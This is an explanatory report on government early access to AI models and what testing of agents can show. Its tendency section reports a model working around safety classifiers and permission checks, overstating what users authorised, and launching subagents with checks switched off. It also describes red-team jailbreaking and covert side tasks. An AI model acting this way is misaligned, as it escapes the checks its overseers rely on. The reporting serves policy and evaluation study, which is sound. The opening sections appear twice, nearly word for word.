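# Early government access to AI models, and what independent evaluation can verify about AI agents in use

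## What is pre-deployment access, and what can a test be a test of?

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test an AI model before its developer releases it. The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Both look mainly for abilities relevant to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Developers take part voluntarily. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Its access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House reportedly asked companies to hold new models back.

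These bodies receive a model, or some version of one, but people increasingly use AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. The model is only one part of the agent, so a result about the model may not hold for the agent.

### One task, step by step

The scaffold (also called a harness) is the software around a model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the scaffold works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In his example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project.

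The scaffold puts other text ahead of the user's one-line request before sending it to the model. This text includes general instructions and a list of tools the model may call: a command line, a planning tool, web search, and anything the user has plugged in. It also states which folder the agent is working in, which folders it may write to, whether it has network access, and when it must ask the user's permission to run a command.

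The model receives all of this as one long prompt and generates a reply. In Bolin's example, the first reply is a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the command, adds the printed file to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model can then request an edit, and then perhaps a check of the result. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of another tool request. In this example, the message reports that the model has added the diagram. The message ends the turn, but the main product is the changed file on the user's machine.

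A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. If the prompt grows too long for the model, the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version, so the scaffold also determines what information the model still has late in a long job. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the scaffold executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and controls when the loop ends.

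So one model can make several quite different agents. If Codex can read a folder but not write to it, the README job stalls until the user steps in. If it has network access and standing approval for every command, the same model, given the same request, could publish the change before anyone had looked at it. Codex also runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits which files and networks a command can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools the user connects from elsewhere, which need their own guardrails. Two customers with the same model and the same copy of Codex can therefore have agents with different limits, because one of them connected an extra tool.

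Safeguards make as much difference as tools do. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or harmful action, from training to monitoring and human approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests.) Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks, and Anthropic offers direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain risky requests to the earlier Fable 5, such as some chemistry questions, went automatically to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

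The deployed configuration is the exact combination of model version, scaffold, permissions and safeguards that users get. It is easy to lose track of. For example, Anthropic's summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but a few pages later the company says it has "no safeguards". Anthropic promises to state in each section whether it evaluated Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1, and anyone using the results needs to know this as much as the score.

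### From checkpoint to release

During training, the developer saves versions of the model at various points, called checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots. The first phase of training, on a huge body of text, gives the model most of its knowledge. A later phase, post-training, shapes it into an assistant that behaves in particular ways and refuses some requests. Developers may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't prevent testers from measuring what the model can do.

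The company then starts using the model internally. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, and reports what the monitoring caught. Outside testing tends to come at about this stage, late in the sequence and under time pressure. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports, for instance, that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. So "pre-deployment" means before public release. The developer's own staff may already have been running agents on the model for some time, and a test at this stage comes too late to check that use.

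External evaluators do not always test the version that is released. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September models itself, and unless it notes otherwise, the figures come from the final snapshots. It says that external evaluators test "different iterations of the model", for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A version without harmlessness training shows more of what the model can do, but ordinary customers will never use it, so someone has to justify applying the findings to the released product.

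Developers keep changing the product after release. For example, they retune classifiers, the separate models that scan requests, answers or actions and block or flag some of them. When Anthropic published its system card on 1 September, it had not yet made Mythos 5.1's relaxed cyber safeguards available to vetted users, but promised to do so "in the near future". Such a change would create a new deployed configuration even if the weights stayed the same.

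### Four different claims

A test can support at least four kinds of claim about a model, which need different evidence. The phrase "passed its safety tests" doesn't distinguish between these claims.

A capability claim describes what a model can do when a competent person tries to get the most out of it. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, which is its CB-1 threshold. It also judges, with some stated uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold at which it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Neither judgement shows whether a member of the public can get such help from Fable 5.1, because that depends on the blocks around the model, which the capability tests deliberately leave out.

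Claims about tendency concern what a model does without being told to, or when it has room to choose. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases of it launching subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. These came to fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. I would be cautious about applying the figure to other settings, because it describes the company's own workload and counts only what the monitoring caught.

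## What is pre-deployment access, and what can a test be a test of?

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test an artificial intelligence model before its developer releases it. The main government testers are the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Both mainly test for abilities that affect national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Developers take part voluntarily. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. AISI's access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House reportedly asked companies to hold new models back.

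These bodies receive a model, or some version of one, but people increasingly use AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. Because the model is only one part of the agent, a result about the model may not carry over to the agent.

### One task, step by step

The scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the scaffold works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project.

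Before the model receives the user's one-line request, the scaffold puts other text in front of it. The scaffold supplies general instructions and a list of tools the model may call: a command line, a planning tool, web search, and anything the user has plugged in. It also specifies which folder the agent is working in, which folders it may write to, whether it has network access, and when it must ask the user's permission to run a command.

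The model receives all of this as one long prompt and generates a reply. In Bolin's example, the first reply is a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the command, adds the printed file to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model can then request an edit, and perhaps another command to check the result. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool request. In this example, the message says that it has added the diagram. The message ends the turn, but the main product is the changed file on the user's machine.

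A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the prompt grows too long for the model, the scaffold replaces it with a condensed version, so the scaffold also controls what information the model still has late in a long task. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that the model does the reasoning at each step, while the scaffold executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

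One model can therefore make several different agents. If Codex can read a folder but not write to it, the README job stalls until the user steps in. If it has network access and standing approval for every command, the same model, with the same request, could publish the change before anyone had looked at it. According to Bolin, Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits which files and networks a command can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools that the user connects from elsewhere, which need their own guardrails. So two customers with the same model and the same copy of Codex can have agents with different limits if one of them has connected an extra tool.

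Safeguards make as much difference as tools do. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or harmful action, from training to monitoring and human approval. A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks, and Anthropic offers direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), certain risky requests to the earlier Fable 5, including some chemistry questions, went automatically to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

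The deployed configuration is the exact combination of model version, scaffold, permissions and safeguards that users get. It is easy to lose track of. In its summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but a few pages later as having "no safeguards". The company commits to stating which of the two it evaluated each time, and anyone using the results needs that label as much as the score.

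### From checkpoint to release

During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots). The first phase of training, on a huge body of text, gives the model most of its knowledge. A later phase, post-training, shapes it into an assistant that declines some requests. Developers may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, so that refusals don't keep testers from measuring what the model can do.

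The company then starts using the model internally. Anthropic, for example, was monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1 before it released the model. Outsiders usually get access at about this stage, late in the sequence and for a limited time. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. So "pre-deployment" means before the public gets the model. The developer's staff may have been running agents on it for some time by then, and a test at this stage comes too late to be a check on that use.

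Outside evaluators do not always test the version that ships. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September models itself, and unless it notes otherwise, the figures come from the final snapshots. Its external evaluators test "different iterations of the model", which can mean a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Testing a version without harmlessness training is useful because it shows more of what the model can do. But ordinary customers will never use that version, so someone has to argue that a finding about it also applies to the product.

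The product keeps changing after release. Developers retune classifiers, the separate models that scan requests, answers or actions and block or flag some of them. When Anthropic published its system card on 1 September, it had not yet given vetted users access to Mythos 5.1 with relaxed cyber safeguards, but promised to do so "in the near future". Changes like these create a new deployed configuration even if the weights stay the same.

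### Four different claims

A test can support at least four kinds of claim, which require different evidence, so it is misleading to say that a model "passed its safety tests" as if there were one thing to pass.

A capability claim describes what a model can do when a competent person tries to get the most out of it. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (its CB-1 threshold). It also judges, with some stated uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold at which it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Neither judgement settles whether a member of the public can get such help from Fable 5.1, because that depends on the blocks around the model.

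Claims about tendency concern what a model does without being told to, or when it has room to choose. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases of it launching subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic interprets them as attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own. The figure does not generalise well to other settings, because it describes the company's own workload and counts only what the monitoring caught.

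A model's tendency to stray by itself is also easy to confuse with the effect of an attack. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises guidance on "control incidents" that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026. An action counts as a control incident only if it was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection), the guidance treats it as instructed, so the episode is evidence of weak defences rather than of a tendency to stray.

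A safeguard claim is about how well those defences hold. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from 2026, describes how AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, tested a chatbot that had declined to explain how to make anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These results are good evidence that skilled people could get past the safeguards of the day. They do not show that the tips would have been much use to a hacker, which is a capability question, and they have no bearing on whether an agent doing an ordinary task will switch off a permission check.

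The last kind of claim, about how the deployed configuration behaves, requires a test of that configuration. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic then tested the model on claude.ai, its chat site, where the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types) includes safety instructions. The model handled harmful requests better there. A business that builds an agent on the same weights with its own system prompt cannot count on that improvement. A chat test also does not show how the model behaves when it can use a command line.

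The four claims sometimes affect one another. Of the models Anthropic has tested, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable of completing covert side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This capability result makes a low count of bad behaviour somewhat less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that the model tends to behave badly.

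### Who does the testing

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute. According to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the responsible minister to a House of Lords committee, the Prime Minister announced the institute, the permanent successor to a government taskforce, on 26 October 2023. When its chair arrived in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher. Nearly a year later, the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report counted more than 30 technical staff, and the AI Security Institute now reports over 100. It was renamed on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* rules out work on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

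The American body began similarly but has since been renamed twice. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after its 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration turned it into CAISI in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers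 from May of that year use the name CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

Several other countries have founded similar institutes, but early access is rarer. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that only Britain and the United States had it.

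Organisations outside government also test AI models. METR, a non-profit research group, tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic cites the findings as consistent with its own view that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name two British firms that also do testing, Apollo Research and Faculty AI. Developers also hire outside workers. Anthropic, for example, uses data-work platforms to engage crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Some assessors now work inside the companies as embedded evaluators.

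Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman whose bill would make government reviews mandatory, argues that private testers cannot replace the state because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, MeriTalk reports. His point about clearances is fair for weapons work that draws on classified knowledge. It applies less to CAISI's own evaluations, which are unclassified, than to those of the defence and intelligence agencies it coordinates with.

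## On what terms do governments get early access?

Two parts of the United States government run separate schemes for testing AI models early. CAISI makes agreements with developers and tests for several kinds of risk. Under a June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA) has the main say in deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking. Britain relies only on agreements. The European Union has a law, but it applies mostly after a model has reached the market.

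### The CAISI agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the older partners as OpenAI and Anthropic.

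The agreements cover tests before release, assessments after release, and other research. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet available to the public. The total doesn't show how many major releases CAISI saw in advance, because it combines tests before and after release and could include several evaluations of the same model.

NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Tests of these versions measure what a model can do, but they are poor evidence of how well the public version's safeguards work. CAISI also has experience with secure tests of both models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

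In 2025, CAISI's brief was to lead unclassified evaluations. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Gottheimer's point about security clearances can therefore also apply to some of CAISI's work.

NIST's announcement doesn't specify a minimum length of access, what a developer must hand over, or what happens if CAISI finds a serious problem shortly before a launch. The only remedy it mentions is "voluntary product improvements", which a developer can decline to make.

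CAISI has also lost two directors this year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), a story from November. The first lost the job within days of his hiring in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. So even if developers are still sending it their models, outsiders have little way of knowing what CAISI finds.

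### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order deals mostly with defending computer networks, but Section 3 covers access to models.

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency). They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. NIST is therefore consulted on the scheme but doesn't lead it. The commerce secretary joined the list only in the signed version, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the order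 with its May draft by the lobbying firm BGR.

The officials' first job was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves this decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.

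"Such a determination" is slightly ambiguous. It follows a phrase about the threshold, so it could mean deciding where to set the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal from a Washington policy group, takes it to mean both. This is probably right, because somebody has to designate the models and the order names no other official to do it.

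The second job was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government would also help choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

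Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, and to the public in mid-November. The government could have the model from 1 September, and its 30 days would end when the group got access. The developer might then retrain the model or change its safeguards in the six weeks before the public launch. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government the model for only three days would still comply with the order.

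The May draft allowed a window of up to 90 days, but some people in the industry wanted 14, BGR reports. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defending the final order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

The scheme covers only hacking. A model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The government must protect what it receives, with rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These rules should make companies more willing to share, but they also limit what the government can tell the public.

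Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much institutional machinery it builds. It also describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release, which overlooks the CAISI agreements of four weeks earlier. Its point about machinery is stronger, because once the NSA maintains a benchmark and has staff to run it, a later Congress could make the tests compulsory without having to invent them.

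### The unpublished framework

The officials met their deadline. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said they had completed the framework and were discussing next steps. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

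The White House deliberately withheld its framework for testing AI models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners. It is unclear whether the White House has released any of the framework since then.

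There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train on the tasks if they saw them, and a detailed list of what the NSA considers dangerous hacking would also interest attackers. But the White House could publish how long the government usually keeps a model, which version it receives and whether any developer has refused to take part, without revealing any test questions. Without those details, readers can't tell much from a company's announcement that it has "completed government review".

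### The export directive of June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing power, the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The company called the directive a misunderstanding and worked to get access restored.

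The Commerce Department issued the directive after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). If so, that finding led to action within days.

The episode is legally consistent with the executive order, because the disclaimer applies only to Section 3 and the government's export powers come from elsewhere. In practice, though, it changes what "voluntary" means for an American developer. A company can decline to submit its model for review, but it knows that the government can cut off its foreign customers at short notice.

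### How Britain lost and regained access

Britain has no comparable power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI depends on the goodwill of developers, and that changing this would take legislation. It became clear in September 2026 that AISI also depends on the goodwill of the White House.

AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received the model, and added that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

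On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official justified the request by saying that the developers are American and that Washington already handled every new frontier model this way. It is unclear how this fits with AISI's early access to Astra. The US may have finished its own review of Astra first, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

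Neither company confirmed the request when the story broke, and CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that they and the White House did not immediately answer Reuters. The best corroboration came from a British official, who confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government played the matter down and said AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies. The timing was awkward because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety.

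The request had no legal force of its own. But it came three months after the export directive, and Anthropic in particular had reason to take it seriously.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of that report, again with no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri treat access as restored after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so it measures how long the public knew about the problem. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, and nobody has said publicly when the White House first made its request.

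AISI is known to have missed only one model, Mythos 5.1, but it probably missed three others: Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI launched the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) presents all three as models that AISI would not get to test, but it relies on Politico's reporting, and neither company replied to Kelly. It is unclear whether AISI received any of the four models after the reversal.

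Without Mythos 5.1, AISI could presumably still have used Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, since it has the same weights and is open to the public. That would have been enough to test Fable's safeguards, but it would have been a poor way to measure what the underlying model can do, because Fable's blocks on biology and cybersecurity cover the subjects AISI most wants to ask about.

### What the European Union can demand

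The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission the power that AISI lacks. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later.

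Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It must give reasons for the demand and set a deadline.

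A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to call for measures to reduce it. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers come late because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore cannot ordinarily demand a checkpoint from a training run, and it has no equivalent of the American 30-day period.

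It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 since August. Before then, it negotiated access to one important model, Anthropic's Mythos. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the agreement on 1 June. Anthropic had launched Mythos in April for a selected group of organisations, so this was at best access before general release. Anthropic also knew that the Commission would soon have legal powers, which may have helped the negotiations.

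### The three compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary agreements and a voluntary framework | Voluntary agreements | Compulsory, with fines for refusing access |
| Timing | Before and after release; up to 30 days before trusted partners get a covered model | Usually before release | Mainly once a model is on the EU market |
| Scope | CAISI: cyber, biological and chemical risks. Order 14409: cyber only | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Compliance with the AI Act, and systemic risks |
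| Publication | CAISI has stopped publishing; the benchmark is classified | AISI publishes selected results | No general duty to publish an evaluation; officials must protect trade secrets |
| Power to delay release | None under the agreements or the order; export controls can cut off foreign users | None | No approval before release; can restrict, withdraw or recall a model afterwards |

Governments rarely have both early access to models and the legal power to require it. The British and American testers see models before release only because developers agree to it. The Commission can legally require access, but it usually has to wait. The American government does have legal force through its export power, but that power is crude. It allowed the government to stop foreigners from using a model, but did not require Anthropic to fix anything.

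All these terms also mainly cover models. Neither NIST's announcement nor the executive order mentions scaffolds or permissions. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with both American schemes without ever showing the government a deployed configuration.

### Is voluntary access good enough?

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed. According to NIST, CAISI and its partners drafted their agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid changes in AI, and the agencies behind Order 14409 had a framework ready in 60 days. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The Commission got access to Mythos sooner by asking for it than it could have by using legal powers.

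Trust may matter more than speed. A company that wants to cooperate can offer a version of its model without safeguards, let its engineers explain odd results, and point out weaknesses that the testers would not have known to look for. A company facing a fine would be more likely to send only the documents the law requires, after its lawyers had read them. De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test the models that mark big jumps in capability. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release.

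This argument is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders don't know what the companies hold back. The vulnerabilities show that voluntary testing finds real problems, but not that compulsory testing would find fewer. A government with the power to demand a model can still ask for voluntary access first, and the AI Act allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests access.

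The first objection to voluntary access is that it can disappear. The September dispute shows that this can happen even when neither party ends the arrangement. AISI wanted the models, and there is no sign that the companies had fallen out with AISI, but a third party intervened. A British law requiring access would therefore have been only a partial remedy. It could have bound a developer that does business in Britain, but the developer would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. The June directive barred all foreign nationals, which on its face included AISI's British staff.

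Under a voluntary agreement, the developer controls the terms. It can choose which version of a model to hand over and how long testers have with it, and it can end the arrangement if the results become inconvenient. Even a company acting in good faith will tend to offer little testing time and a nearly finished model if it is in a hurry to launch. The testers will tend to accept, since a company that finds them difficult may not come back.

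Political pressure could also affect the results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if companies are also hiring their own evaluators. Signatories of the White House's September accord have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

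The Federation of American Scientists criticizes Order 14409 for having the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide whether a given model meets it. It says nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. If the benchmark left out a kind of attack that a new model was good at, the NSA would find the model below the threshold and leave it undesignated, and the same agency would be responsible for noticing the error. The group also objects that there are no public criteria for trusted partners, so a company that the government turns down cannot tell why.

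As a remedy, the group proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who know the field, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The group accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable, since the centres already work under defence contracts.

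Those contracts are also the weak point of the proposal. The NSA is part of the defence department, so the assessors would be checking the work of one of their sponsor's own agencies. They could be good at catching technical errors, such as a benchmark that misses a type of attack, but they would be less well placed to object if the defence department wanted a model left undesignated for its own reasons. Their review would also have to fit inside a window of 30 days at most, unless they assessed the benchmark in advance and left the individual models to the NSA.

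## What do government testers do with a model before release?

AISI's published tests of hacking ability show in some detail what happens after a developer hands over a model. The testers turn the model into an agent, run it several times on the same task, score the runs, read the record of what the agent did, and tell the developer what they found. How they do this affects what the final score means.

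### The steps of an evaluation

The developer decides which version the testers get, and this can change the result. In spring 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed a simulated attack twice as often. AISI concluded in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that measured ability can jump between versions of one model without any new release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first launched.

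Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its capabilities, and one with every safeguard switched on to test the safeguards. Some tests use a setting in between. For example, OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) on the model with its trained refusals but without the classifiers that surround it in the product. The results measure how well the model resists by itself and probably understate how hard the whole product is to trick.

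The testers then connect the model to a scaffold and set a computing budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A larger budget gives the agent more room to reason, try things and recover from mistakes. For its set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the limit low to compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the scores understate what the newest models can do. Within this limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. A report that a model failed a task therefore means little without the budget.

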